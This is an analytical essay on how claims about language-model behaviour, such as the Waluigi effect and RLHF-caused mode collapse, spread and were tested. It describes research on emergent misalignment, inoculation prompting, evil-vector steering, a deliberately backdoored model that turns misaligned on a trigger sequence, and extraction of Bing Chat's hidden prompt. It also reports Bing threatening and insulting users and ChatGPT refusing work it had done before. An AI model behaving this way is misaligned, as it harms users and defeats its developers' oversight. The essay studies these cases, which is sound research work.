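They call this inoculation prompting, and they also tested it on emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models on insecure code, on examples of cheating to get a reward, and on the unpopular tastes described above. In all three cases, opening each training example with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the misalignment that the models showed after training, when the line was removed. The models still learned the narrow habits, such as writing insecure code.

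Tan and colleagues argue that the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, so training changes the model less. In next-token training, if a model gives a behavior probability p and the behavior occurs in a share q of the training examples, the average push on the behavior's score is q − p. If every example is malicious, q = 1, and a model that gives malice a 2% probability gets a push of 0.98. If the instruction raises that probability to 90%, the push is only 0.1.

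An inoculation prompt has to describe the trait. A made-up trigger word in front of the insecure code did nothing, and neither did a placebo that resembled a successful instruction but didn't mention the errors in the code. In another test, the team taught a model that "Alice" writes in capitals and "Bob" speaks Spanish. Prompts that relied on such an association worked as inoculations only after the model had learned it.

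The inoculated models mostly kept the behavior they had started with. They didn't acquire the opposite of what the instruction requested, so these results don't vindicate Nardo, even though researchers asked for evil and got a good model. More usefully for his theory, the results show that a model can fail to learn a trait if the training prompt already accounts for it. A developer who trained a chatbot on kind answers, always with a prompt calling it kind, might find it less kind than expected once the prompt was gone. The chatbot would have failed to learn kindness, but cruelty wouldn't be easier to reach than it was before training.

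Some inoculated models do resemble waluigis in another way, since they behave well by default but prompts can still bring out the bad behavior. Telling a model inoculated on insecure code "You write insecure code" can make it broadly misaligned, even though that sentence doesn't ask for malice and never appeared in training. Tan and colleagues find this mysterious. But these models had learned from thousands of bad examples, so they show that bad training can leave a hidden weakness, not that good training creates one.

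The same is true of a model that the team deliberately gave a hidden trigger, or backdoor. They trained it on 6,000 insecure programs whose prompts contained a special sequence of characters and 6,000 secure ones whose prompts didn't. It gave misaligned answers when the sequence was present and good ones otherwise. This closely resembles the deceptive waluigi that Nardo described in the comments, which waits for a trigger phrase. The experiment shows that a language model can behave this way, but this one learned to from 6,000 examples that paired the trigger with insecure code, and ordinary training for good behavior includes nothing like that.

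### Training on evil text and getting less evil

*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) compared inoculation prompting with a related method called preventative steering. This method adds an "evil" vector to the model's activations during training instead of adding an evil instruction, then removes the vector for testing. The vector is the model's average activations over evil answers minus the average over answers that were not evil.

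They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on moderately or intensely evil answers. They then asked it 20 questions ten times each, and another model scored the replies for evil from 0 to 100:

| Training data | No defense | Evil prompts | Evil vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately evil | 34.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Intensely evil | 91.7 | 31.6 | 33.3 |

Stronger versions of both methods worked almost completely, but they also stopped the model from learning harmless habits in the same data. Even at the strengths in the table, a model trained on evil answers in capital letters used capitals only about half the time, compared with 99% without a defense.

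Random and neutral prompts left 97% and 95% of the evil in place, so the prompt's content matters. If the model had only learned to be evil when the prompt or vector was present, any distinctive prompt should have worked. Context still had some effect, because most of the remaining evil disappeared when the system prompt used for testing differed from the one used in training. A model can therefore look much better or worse than it is if the direct test uses only one prompt.

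Grant and colleagues took a model that was already bad, with a score of 34.3, and trained it further on evil text. Adding the evil vector during this training lowered the score to 2.1, while single evil prompts lowered it by only 8.7 points on average.

In this case, training on a trait leaves a model with much less of it than before, and the formula above suggests how. If 70% of the training answers are evil but the vector raises the model's probability of an evil answer to 90%, the push is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, and training reduces the trait. Grant and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. Ordinary training on evil text pushed the activations further in the evil direction, and adding the vector reversed the push. When they forced the push toward or away from evil, the model learned more or less of the trait, respectively, but this accounts for only part of either method's effect.

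Both methods also reduced how much optimism the model learned, one of the six traits tested, so the mechanism doesn't depend on the trait being bad. In principle, a developer who steered a model too strongly toward kindness while training it on kind answers could make it less kind. But this would depend on an unusual feature of the training procedure, and Nardo's claim was about ordinary fine-tuning and RLHF.

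Bringing out the bad character during training also resembles the "shattering" strategy of Lee and colleagues. But the experiments don't test their theorem, because it concerns an explicit step that suppresses the bad persona, and Grant and colleagues trained on evil answers throughout.

### Easier to steer in any direction

Even if someone ran the direct test and found that the polite copy was easier to make rude, there would still be a rival explanation. A commenter on *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* argued in 2023 that more pre-training helps a model understand subtle requests, and that fine-tuning lets users get what they want from simpler prompts, so a more capable model should also respond to stranger jailbreaks. On this view, the polite copy would turn rude more readily because it responds more readily to prompts in general.

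The commenter suggested registering predictions in advance and testing base and fine-tuned models blind. That would stop the testers' expectations from affecting the scores, but it wouldn't separate the two explanations, because fine-tuned models differ from base models in capability as well as character. The neutral copy solves most of this problem, but perhaps not all of it, since polite answers could teach instruction-following better than neutral ones.

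The remedy is to ask both copies for unrelated traits as well, such as talking like a pirate. If the polite copy is simply easier to steer, it should be better at this too. Let L be the logarithm of the odds that a copy shows the requested trait. The part of the effect that is specific to the opposite trait is

W = [L(polite copy, rude) − L(neutral copy, rude)] − [L(polite copy, pirate) − L(neutral copy, pirate)]

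Suppose the polite copy is rude in 40% of its answers when asked to be, and the neutral copy in 20%. The difference in log-odds is 0.98, which on its own would suggest a strong Waluigi effect. If the polite copy also talks like a pirate 60% of the time and the neutral copy 37%, the second difference is 0.94, so W is only 0.04 and nearly all of the apparent effect would come from general steerability. If both copies talked like pirates equally often, W would be 0.98, and Nardo would have a result that general steerability couldn't explain.

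Talking like a pirate isn't enough as the only comparison, because some traits are easier to elicit than others. The researchers would need a range of unrelated traits, with success rates far enough from 0% and 100% to leave room to rise or fall. They could also vary the number of polite examples and replace the rest with neutral ones, so that every copy of the model got the same amount of training. On Nardo's account, rudeness should become easier to elicit as the share of polite examples rises, while the ability to talk like a pirate should stay about the same.

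## Other widely shared explanations that were later checked

Janus's explanation was false and nobody had properly tested Nardo's, but two cases are too few to show whether popular explanations for odd model behavior are usually wrong or untested. Three other explanations from 2023 also spread widely and were later checked in some way. They concerned Bing Chat's hostility, the length of GPT-4's answers in December, and GPT-4's inconsistent answers at temperature 0. These cases were hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate, and explanations that get checked are probably more famous, or more doubtful, than most.

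### Bing Chat's missing RLHF

Microsoft opened a preview of its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and users soon posted screenshots of it threatening and insulting them. The LessWrong post *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* collected the most striking ones. In one, the chatbot told a user that its rules mattered more than not harming the user. In another, it insisted that the year was 2022 and said the user's phone might have a virus.

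ChatGPT rarely did anything like this without a jailbreak. An essay in Communications of the ACM called ChatGPT and Bing close siblings, since Microsoft was presumably using OpenAI's technology, and said many people couldn't explain the difference. The LessWrong post suggested a "scary hypothesis" that Bing ran on a larger model and that such behavior is harder to train out of larger models.

Gwern proposed a less alarming explanation in the comments. He guessed that Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned a GPT-4 model on sample dialogues and let it put web search results into its own prompt, rather than using an RLHF model from the GPT-3 family. Microsoft and OpenAI were partners but guarded what they shared. In *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT*, Simon Willison quotes Gwern's suspicion that OpenAI wouldn't have handed over years of user feedback. Microsoft would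 then have used data from its earlier chatbots instead, which Gwern expected to be full of small talk and emoji.

Gwern guessed that the model was GPT-4, that it hadn't gone through RLHF, and that the lack of RLHF explained the hostility.

The evidence about which model Bing used was mixed until Microsoft settled the question about a month later. An anonymous source had told Gwern that it wasn't GPT-4, while Mikhail Parakhin, who worked on Bing, had tweeted that it was the best model OpenAI had produced. On 14 March, the day OpenAI announced GPT-4, GeekWire reported that Microsoft had confirmed that anyone who had used the Bing preview in the previous five weeks had used an early version of GPT-4. Fortune (2023) quoted the same statement.

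Gwern guessed this correctly when most people outside the two companies had little to go on. But the confirmation didn't favor either explanation of the hostility, because the scary hypothesis also predicted a newer and larger model.

Gwern later added a note to his comment saying that Bing was now confirmed to be a GPT-4 model without RLHF. The evidence for the second half is weaker:

- Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's responsible AI engineering team, described the training in a launch presentation. Gwern found nothing resembling ChatGPT's training in it, only supervised learning. But a speaker at a product launch can easily leave out a training stage.
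- The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against launching without more training, which it needed to reduce inaccurate or bizarre responses. Gwern called this further proof that Microsoft had skipped RLHF. "More training" could equally have meant more or better examples to imitate.
- Bing often repeated the same opening with small variations, which commenters thought unlike the repetition of RLHF models. Repetition is common in base models, but bad fine-tuning data could also cause it.

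A commenter proposed testing for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. Using OpenAI's API, the commenter had found it in some of the RLHF and FeedME models but in none of the base models. Bing argued with its users, so perhaps it was closer to a base model. Even if the pattern held, the test couldn't distinguish RLHF from FeedME, because some models of both kinds were sycophantic. Gwern also thought the evidence was ambiguous, because Bing was fairly polite until someone started an argument.

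There is also direct testimony that Microsoft used RLHF. In a New Yorker article about Microsoft and OpenAI, written after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, Charles Duhigg named RLHF as the method Microsoft had used to tune its version of GPT-4. Hundreds of workers saw two answers side by side and chose the better one. Gwern admitted that he didn't know how to reconcile this with Bing's behavior. He suspected that Duhigg's sources at Microsoft were describing training done after the trouble in February, but allowed that Microsoft might have used RLHF from the start, so incompetently that nobody noticed.

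If a model with bad RLHF can behave the same as a model with no RLHF, it is impossible to tell from Bing's behavior which kind of model it was. Text-davinci-002's training method couldn't be determined from its behavior either.

Even if Microsoft had skipped RLHF, that would not show that skipping it made Bing hostile. Text-davinci-002 had no RLHF of its own, and it was bland, not hostile. A commenter similarly noted that Bing repeated itself far more than text-davinci-002 or an early-2022 version of LaMDA, both trained without RLHF. The commenter concluded that Microsoft had trained Bing much worse than good supervised fine-tuning would allow. On this view, the quality of the training examples mattered more than the lack of RLHF.

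Another commenter found this plausible but was skeptical, and offered to bet on it. The commenter predicted that Bing's failures would be substantially more catastrophic than ChatGPT's if Microsoft tried to fix Bing using only supervised training. Nobody outside Microsoft could have judged the bet without knowing which methods the company had used.

Bing's hidden prompt seemed to contain rules about resisting manipulation, which might have made Bing's replies sound suspicious of users. Bing could also find articles about its own behavior through web search, and these could have affected its replies. Alternatively, Microsoft might have deliberately trained a more assertive character and chosen its personality badly.

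Commenters tried to learn more by getting Bing to reveal its hidden prompt, but disagreed about whether the results were real. One had extracted the text many times and noticed that it changed when Microsoft updated Bing, which suggests that much of it was genuine. Gwern replied that the leaked versions described abilities Bing couldn't have and left out example dialogues that Parakhin had said were there. He added that if the leaked text correctly said that Bing was GPT-4, the model could still have guessed this, just as people outside Microsoft had. A model's correct statement about itself is therefore poor evidence that it had access to the answer.

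Microsoft gave a different explanation in its review of Bing Chat's first week, which is quoted in the comments on *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*. It said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft later limited conversation length. Long sessions can't be the whole explanation, because one commenter had only about four interactions with Bing, and in one of them it became defensive and suspicious after an innocent question about ASCII art (pictures made of keyboard characters).

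The part about tone has some independent support. Dave Willner, then OpenAI's head of trust and safety, said that GPT-4 had tended to be "a bit of a mirror" when it first came out of training, and could encourage a user who was considering self-harm. OpenAI then spent six months fine-tuning it with human feedback, which removed some of this behavior. That fits Gwern's story, in which Microsoft released a powerful model before anyone had finished training it to behave well. OpenAI's own GPT-4 was no smaller and didn't become known for threatening people, which is evidence that size alone is not enough to cause such behavior.

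Microsoft's and OpenAI's versions differed in their example dialogues, hidden prompts and web access, as well as in RLHF. To isolate the effect of the missing RLHF stage, someone would have to add only RLHF to Microsoft's fine-tuned model, keep the prompt and search results fixed, and count the hostile replies before and after. Microsoft or OpenAI could have done this. Without such a test, Gwern's explanation is a good guess that has been only partly confirmed.

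### A winter break for GPT-4

Late in 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy. It gave shorter answers and sometimes refused to do work it had done before. One popular explanation was that the model had learned from its training text that people slow down in December. ChatGPT's hidden prompt includes the current date, so a December date could have led the model to do the same.

Simulator theory makes this explanation reasonable, even though it sounds like a joke. If the date in a prompt makes some authors more likely than others, and those authors write less in December, a December date should make the predicted text shorter. Anyone with API access can easily test this by changing the date.

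Rob Lynch, head of product at the legal data company UniCourt, tested whether the month given in the system prompt changed the length of GPT-4 Turbo's answers. He repeatedly gave it the same programming task, implementing a machine learning method without libraries. One system prompt said it was May and the other said it was December. In the figures Willison reproduces, the 477 answers for May had a mean length of 4,298, and the 477 for December had a mean length of 4,086. TechSpot's *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled* says that Lynch was counting characters. A t-test, which compares two averages, gave a p-value below 0.00000023. If the month made no difference and the test's assumptions held, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in four million experiments.

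The effect was small despite the tiny p-value. The December answers were 212 characters shorter on average, or about 5%. The p-value implies that the lengths had a standard deviation of roughly 630 characters, about three times the difference in averages. If the lengths were normally distributed, a randomly chosen December answer would be shorter than a randomly chosen May answer about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the month had no effect.

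Wccftech's *A Statistically Significant Test Proves That OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo is Particularly Lazy* presented the test as proof of the winter break explanation. TechSpot reported that someone had independently reproduced the result, but still called it inconclusive. CIO Dive reported that some users had trouble reproducing it.

DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* reports that Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, concluded that the t-test was invalid because the lengths of ChatGPT's answers aren't normally distributed. He then ran a test suited to such data and found no significant difference.

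The objection about normality is weaker than it sounds, because skewed lengths alone are unlikely to produce a p-value of 0.0000002 if there were no real difference. A t-test depends on how the averages would vary from one experiment to the next, and with 477 answers per month, those averages should be close to normally distributed even if the individual lengths are fairly skewed.

Arawjo's failure to find a difference is more damaging to Lynch's claim, but a null result from a small sample is much weaker evidence. If the effect were as large as Lynch reported, a standard test with 50 answers per month would miss it about 60% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 140 answers per month.

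The order of sampling could also matter. If someone collects all the May answers before the December answers, any change on OpenAI's servers in between will look like an effect of the month. Alternating between the two prompts would prevent this.

Even a reproducible difference wouldn't establish the holiday explanation, because Lynch compared only two months and almost any change to a prompt can slightly change the length of an answer. If the explanation were right, answers should also be shorter around Christmas than in early December, for example, and longer again in January. Testing several dates in every month would show whether answer lengths follow the working year or vary from date to date without that pattern.

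Another reason for doubt is that a 5% reduction in length is too small for most users to notice and can't explain why ChatGPT would refuse a task. Fortune (2024) also describes users whose chatbot denied being able to browse the internet until they typed "yes you can", which has no obvious connection with December.

A change to the model itself would be a more ordinary explanation. A researcher named Zou, speaking to CIO Dive, compared the complaints with unintended changes that he and other researchers at Stanford and Berkeley had reported in July 2023. They had found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got significantly worse over time in some cases. To test for such a change, one would compare different versions of the model while keeping the date in the prompt fixed. Lynch's experiment couldn't detect it because he changed the date and used the same model throughout.

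Fortune reported in February 2024 that Altman said ChatGPT should now be much less lazy. This suggests that the complaints weren't entirely imaginary, but it doesn't identify the cause. Either a repair or the end of the holidays could explain an improvement between December and February. Nobody showed that the winter holidays made GPT-4 do less work, and the best-known evidence for this would explain only a small part of the complaints even if it were sound.

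### Different answers at temperature 0

At temperature 0, the software always chooses the most likely token, so the same prompt should produce the same answer every time, but GPT-4's answers varied. *你有没深入想过,什么造成了GPT-4的输出很随机?*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that someone asked OpenAI's technical staff about this at a developers' roundtable. The staff said they were confused too, and that the cause might be a bug or some uncertainty in optimized floating-point calculations. Users had asked the same question about Codex, OpenAI's programming model, in 2021.

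Floating-point numbers are the rounded numbers that computers use in place of exact ones. Because of the rounding, the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100 + 0.4 = 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 100 + 0.8 = 101

In the first line, rounding removes each 0.4 as soon as the computer adds it. In the second, the two small numbers add up to enough that rounding doesn't remove them. Real models keep more digits, so the differences are much smaller, but each token requires an enormous number of additions.

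A reply in *A question on determinism*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, explains how a tiny error can change an answer. If the two most likely tokens have almost the same probability, the error can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer can then change completely. Even if each token has only a 0.1% chance of such a reversal, about 39% of 500-token answers will contain at least one. A tiny error should be much less likely to change the answer when the model gives its first choice a probability of 99%, as text-davinci-002 often did.

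The developer Sherman Chann thought that floating-point errors weren't enough to explain GPT-4's non-determinism. His blog post, *Non-determinism in GPT-4 is caused by Sparse MoE*, is dated 4 August 2023 in Best of AI's summary. His explanation depends on a mixture of experts (MoE), a kind of network in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. He got the idea from the Google DeepMind paper *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts*.

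A company serving many users processes their requests together in batches. In many mixture-of-experts (MoE) designs, each expert accepts only a limited number of tokens per batch. If an expert has room for 100 tokens and the router sends it 110, ten have to go to another expert or skip the step. A user's token might therefore reach the expert in a quiet batch but not in a busy one. The model would always produce the same outputs for the same whole batch, but its answer to one person's prompt would depend on the other requests in the batch.

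Chann supported this with measurements showing that GPT-4, and possibly some GPT-3.5 models, varied substantially more at temperature 0 than OpenAI's other models. He suggested that GPT-3.5 Turbo might also be a mixture of experts.

The measurements show that some models varied more than others, but not why, because OpenAI's models also differed in size, hardware and number of users. A popular model's batches change more from one moment to the next. Chann's title nevertheless states the cause as a fact. On OpenAI's forum, a user in *Why the API output is inconsistent even after the temperature is* more cautiously listed the mixture of experts and floating-point errors as the two most convincing theories.

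The floating-point theory was also incomplete. Adding numbers in a different order can change the total, but that doesn't explain why a computer repeating the same calculation would use a different order. The usual explanation was that a graphics chip splits the work among many cores, and the order depends on which core finishes first. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, examined this explanation and named it the "concurrency + floating point" hypothesis. Willison (2025) wrote in *11th September 2025* that he, like many others, had believed it.

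Thinking Machines traced the variation to the size of the batch instead. A single line of code can demonstrate the effect by multiplying one table of numbers by another, first all at once and then one row at a time, and comparing the results. The results would be identical in exact arithmetic, but on a real chip they can differ because the software divides up the additions differently for large and small jobs. Even if the cores always finish in the same order and the server processes every batch of a given size the same way, a user can still see different answers, because the batch size depends on how many other people are using the service.

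People who blamed floating-point arithmetic were right about the rounding but wrong about what changed the order of operations. The variation comes from floating-point math combined with different batch sizes, according to a user in an OpenAI forum thread that shares its title with the post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

Chann was wrong to treat the mixture of experts as necessary for the variation. Every language model multiplies large tables of numbers, so batch size can affect the output even without experts. But he was right that other people's requests could change the answer you get, which the explanation based on racing cores leaves out. Competition for experts could also have added to the variation in GPT-4. Ruling that out would require measuring how often GPT-4's router turned tokens away, which outsiders can't do. It is therefore less certain that Chann was wrong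 about GPT-4 than that batch size can affect language models in general.

None of these three explanations was settled as cleanly as janus's claim about text-davinci-002:

| Behavior | Proposed cause | What tested the explanation | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat threatened users | Microsoft had tuned GPT-4 without RLHF | Microsoft's confirmation of the model; conflicting reports about its training | About a month for the model | GPT-4 confirmed, lack of RLHF disputed, cause of the hostility untested |
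| ChatGPT gave shorter answers and refused work | The model imitated people's December habits | Attempts to repeat Lynch's experiment | Soon after his post | Conflicting results; the reported effect was too small to explain the complaints |
| GPT-4 varied at temperature 0 | Tokens competed for places in a mixture of experts | Thinking Machines' work on batch size | About two years | Variation real; experts not needed to explain it, but not ruled out as a contributor |

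## How the claims spread and how far the corrections reached

Checking an explanation helps only the people who learn the result. LessWrong is useful for tracing how far a result spread, because each post displays a score and a list of later posts and comments that link to it. But votes and links don't show what people believed, so the wording of those later posts and comments matters more than their number.

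### An assumption older than the post

Scott Alexander's article about janus's experiments attributed text-davinci-002's oddities to rewards and punishments weeks before *Mysteries of mode collapse* appeared, so janus didn't start the belief that the model was trained with RLHF.

Alexander's article described janus's findings, so it wasn't an independent source. Janus then cited it in the mode-collapse post, in a sentence about RLHF models favoring certain "random" numbers. Someone who read both would have seen two well-known writers agree, although both relied on janus's experiments.

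Other people used the belief to explain their own observations. One LessWrong user had no idea why a model gave an option labeled J a probability above 90%. After learning that the model was text-davinci-002, a commenter replied that this kind of overconfidence was "almost certainly due to the RLHF" tuning, and that one could no longer read such a model's probabilities as estimates of what text comes next. This advice was sensible for any heavily tuned model, but the commenter gave no source for the training method.

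The belief also supported other explanations. Janus had observed that text-davinci-002 had different attractors for different prompts, while OpenAI's positive-sentiment model ended every story at a wedding party. A commenter suggested that this was because the two models had been trained on different rewards. A reward for answering the user's request would favor different text for each prompt, whereas a reward for cheerfulness would favor weddings however the story began. This could plausibly explain a difference between two reward-trained models, but OpenAI had trained only the positive-sentiment model against a reward. The correction therefore removes the basis for this explanation too, but readers would have to work that out themselves.

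### Scores and links

| Post | Published | Score | Date of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mysteries of mode collapse* | 8 November 2022 | 304 | 21 September 2026 |
| *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* | 19 November 2022 | 71 | 16 July 2026 |
| *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* | 20 March 2023 | 95 | 16 July 2026 |

Janus's original post has the highest score of any LessWrong post from November 2022, 89 points ahead of the next one. The fiftieth-highest post has 74 points, so the separate correction probably ranks just below the top fifty.

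More than a quarter of the original's readers may have heard about the correction, because Janus also put the notice at the top of the original post, where everyone who has opened it since 19 November 2022 could see it. People also have less reason to upvote a two-minute notice than a long post full of strange screenshots, even if they are glad to have read it. And the original's total combines votes from the first eleven days with votes cast after the notice was added.

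The links are a little more informative because they have dates. A copy of janus's post dated 16 July 2026 shows 51 posts and comments linking to it. Four came before the correction, one is the correction itself, and 46 came later. By 23 January 2026, the separate update had only four links, while the original had 44 links made after the correction. One text, a retrospective that Conjecture published four days after the correction, links to both.

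Again, the gap is less serious than it looks. A link to the original leads to the notice, so a writer who knew about the mistake might still have preferred that link. The 51 also include 18 comments, some posts that appeared on two forums, and two pages about LessWrong's annual review of older posts. The four early links are a clearer problem. Two come from copies of a weekly digest dated 16 November, three days before the correction. People rely on digests to avoid opening every post, and they have little reason to open a post later if they have already read about it.

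### What later writers did with the claim

To sort a citation, one has to read the sentence around it. The following twelve texts contain enough to show how the writer used janus's claim, or at least the term "mode collapse":

| Use | Texts |
|---|---|
| Treats RLHF as the cause | The comment about the two rewards; a January 2023 comment on LessWrong; *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* |
| Makes or mentions the correction | A reply to the January comment; a comment under Nardo's post; a notice on another LessWrong post that had made the same mistake; *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*; *openai lied about sft vs rlhf* |
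| Mainly uses the observation or the name | Gwern's reply to the March 2023 post; a later review of janus's post; *Generative AI mode collapse*; *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* |

Five texts contain the correction and three contain the error, but this ratio probably overstates how far the correction spread, because the sample isn't random. A search for discussion of the mistake finds places where somebody pointed it out and mostly misses passing remarks that nobody challenged.

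The January 2023 exchange shows why some citations are hard to classify. A commenter wrote that RLHF gives models different and unintuitive expectations about the world, and cited janus's work on mode collapse. Another commenter replied that janus's post was about a model tuned by supervised learning, so it was evidence that such tuning can produce strange output, not evidence about RLHF. The first commenter answered that RLHF models also show mode collapse, and pointed to janus's section on earlier work.

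Both had a point. The correction didn't affect the over-optimized summarizer or the wedding-party anecdote, which are both in the section on earlier work. But most of janus's evidence came from text-davinci-002. Only a table of samples and a secondhand story can support a claim about RLHF, so someone who cites the whole post for one is wrongly counting a dozen screenshots as evidence too.

The March 2023 rebuttal came four months after the correction. Its author wrote that the connection between RLHF and mode collapse "has stuck" and that several later posts had assumed it, but didn't name those posts, so nobody can check how many there were or whether they relied on text-davinci-002. The February 2025 thread *openai lied about sft vs rlhf* suggests that the correction still hadn't reached everyone. The person who started it had once made the same mistake and raised the subject because it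 didn't seem to be widely known, though that is only one person's impression. A commenter linked to janus's update, which had covered the same mistake.

Some writers had reached a similar conclusion without relying on janus. The 2023 survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* has a passage headed "RL contributes to mode collapse", which cites research papers rather than janus's post and also mentions a study in which RLHF models expressed a narrow range of political views. A later writer who says "RLHF causes mode collapse" therefore didn't necessarily get the idea from LessWrong, and isn't necessarily wrong. The mistake was to use text-davinci-002 as evidence for this claim.

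### How the claim changed in Nardo's hands

Nardo's post is the most prominent text here that repeats the disputed cause. Its section "RLHF promotes mode-collapse" cites "some preliminary evidence from Janus" that RLHF makes a model more likely to fall into an attractor with each token.

Nardo then breaks this claim into effects that janus had not measured. RLHF supposedly enlarges the attractor's basin (the range of texts that lead the model there), makes attractors harder to leave, and makes other states easier to leave. Testing this would require one model from before RLHF and one from after. Researchers would alter the same large set of texts for both models, let each model continue them, and measure how often it returned to the old ending and how long it stayed there.

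Janus had made a handful of edits to one text-davinci-002 answer about bugs. Janus's only evidence of an attractor in a model trained against a reward was the wedding-party story. So Nardo's version was more precise than its source, and it attributed the observation to a training method after janus had withdrawn that attribution. The word "preliminary" is a fair hedge about the amount of evidence, but readers can't tell from it that most of the evidence concerned another method.

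A commenter pointed out the mistake under Nardo's post, but the passage stayed the same. Readers would have found the objection in the comments and janus's notice by following Nardo's reference, but anyone who read only the post would have seen neither.

### Why the mistake was easy to repeat

The original title, "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF", attributed mode collapse to RLHF, and people could see it without opening the post because lists of new posts, search results and link lists show mainly titles. A reader who saw it in passing could have remembered the cause without seeing any evidence for it, and would have had no reason to return when janus shortened the title. The titles of the update and the March rebuttal were more helpful to such readers because they state what is being corrected.

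Before publication, janus may have taken the lack of objections as confirmation. An example with invented numbers shows why this was weak evidence. Suppose janus talked to 40 people, each with a 5% chance of knowing the real method and, if they knew, a 20% chance of mentioning it. Even if the claim was false, there would be about a 67% chance that nobody objected, so their silence should multiply the odds that the claim is true by only 1.5. If everyone who knew the real method were certain to mention it, the same silence would multiply the odds by nearly 8. Janus seems to have reasoned as if everyone who knew would speak up, which was the less realistic case.

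Inconsistent use of the term "RLHF" made matters worse. While explaining the difference between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, one LessWrong commenter complained that the term was becoming confusing because some people used it more narrowly than others. In a loose sense, any training that uses human ratings, including FeedME, is learning from human feedback. Someone using the term that way could call text-davinci-002 an RLHF model without getting any facts wrong. But janus's argument for blaming RLHF depended on reinforcement learning, which FeedME did not use.

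Some people who repeated the claim after November 2022 were probably citing from memory, and Nardo may have been one of them. But a person could also read the correction carefully and still repeat the claim, because Janus wrote in it that little besides the title was affected and that RLHF seemed to cause mode collapse and attractors too. The commenter in the January exchange defended the citation on these grounds. To prevent this, the notice would have had to state which conclusions about RLHF no longer had support, as well as name the model whose training method had changed.

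Finally, the post popularized a convenient name, "mode collapse," which Janus borrowed from work on generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator that often gets stuck producing a few kinds of picture. A reviewer later judged that popularizing the term for language models was the post's biggest contribution. The reviewer also valued the post as an example of research that starts from watching what a model does instead of from a question chosen in advance. The reviewer considered the exact details of the case study less important, but later added that the post contained more useful concepts than they had remembered.

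The term "mode collapse" can be used without accepting the mistaken explanation in janus's post. Gwern's page *Generative AI mode collapse* uses it for a loss of variety after "RLHF or instruction-tuning", which covers text-davinci-002 whichever method one thinks was responsible. Anyone who uses the term this broadly keeps what the post got right, knowingly or not.

### From forum folklore to "empirical phenomenon"

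Nardo defined the Waluigi effect as what happens "after you train" a model to have a desirable property, so anyone who calls some misbehavior a Waluigi effect implicitly blames the training. The term combines an observation (chatbots sometimes do the opposite of what their developers wanted) with an explanation that nobody had tested.

The name spread further on LessWrong than janus's claim did. A copy of Nardo's post, dated 21 July 2026, lists 91 posts and comments that link to it, 36 of them from 2024 or later. Only 10 of the 51 links to janus's post are that recent. The highest-scoring post on that list of 91, *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, appeared in September 2025 and has 770 points, more than Nardo's post.

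Titles alone can't show how many of these writers accept the causal claim. A few posts are about the effect itself, such as *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* and *Super-Luigi = Luigi + (Luigi—Waluigi)*. Others are about moral circles, the LessWrong team or Ayn Rand's view of money, and a writer who mentions the effect in passing in such a post is unlikely to examine it. A 2025 post about how to title a blog post also links to Nardo's post, presumably because its title is memorable.

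These writers had no correction to find. Nardo's concessions about the attractor conjecture are scattered through the comments, and no insider had a document that could settle the argument. Someone who wanted to know whether the effect was real would have had to compare the objections and look for experiments, none of which quite tested it.

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, which contains the formal model of Luigi and Waluigi discussed earlier, Lee and colleagues call the effect "the empirical phenomenon" that training for a property can make its opposite easier to elicit. They cite Nardo's post, the AI Alignment Forum's wiki page on the effect, and a 2025 work by Miller. The first two are hardly independent, since the wiki page is about the idea Nardo named. The paper passed peer review and appeared in the 2026 proceedings of the International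 Conference on Machine Learning.

Nardo presented the effect as fact before Lee and colleagues did, writing that "several people have noticed the following bizarre phenomenon" and keeping the word "conjecture" for the separate claim about attractors. Lee and colleagues weakened the definition slightly. Nardo wrote that the opposite behavior is easier to elicit after training, while they wrote that it "can become" easier, often through prompts or role-play. One clear example would make their version true, but a jailbroken chatbot would count only if someone knew how hard it had been to get the same behavior before training.

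The mistake does little harm to Lee and colleagues' mathematics, because a theorem about probability distributions doesn't depend on whether real chatbots have waluigis. It matters more for later citations, because writers who need a reference for the Waluigi effect can now cite a conference paper, and readers who don't open it may assume it contains experiments. Lee and colleagues include a note limiting how far their results should be applied to trained networks, but readers who see only the citation will miss it.

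### Forums and peer review

The best argument for LessWrong is that corrections can appear there quickly. Janus published the correction eleven days after the post, on the same day as finding OpenAI's footnote, and did not have to persuade an editor. In later public exchanges, one commenter corrected the January 2023 remark, another corrected Nardo, and the March 2023 rebuttal tested a newer model. The rebuttal's author defended posting rough results quickly, provided people remember how rough they are and update when new evidence arrives.

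The first correction came from people who knew the answer and told janus privately, so readers who commented on the post deserve less of the credit. It was quick because those people spoke up and janus was willing to admit the mistake. A less scrupulous writer could have left the post unchanged. Correction through open comments also depends on someone who knows the answer seeing the post. Each repetition of the claim needed its own correction, because a comment below one post didn't reach people reading another.

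A referee probably would not have caught the factual part of the error. A careful referee in 2022 could have checked OpenAI's announcement and the paper by Ouyang and colleagues, but would not have found the method used to train text-davinci-002 in either.

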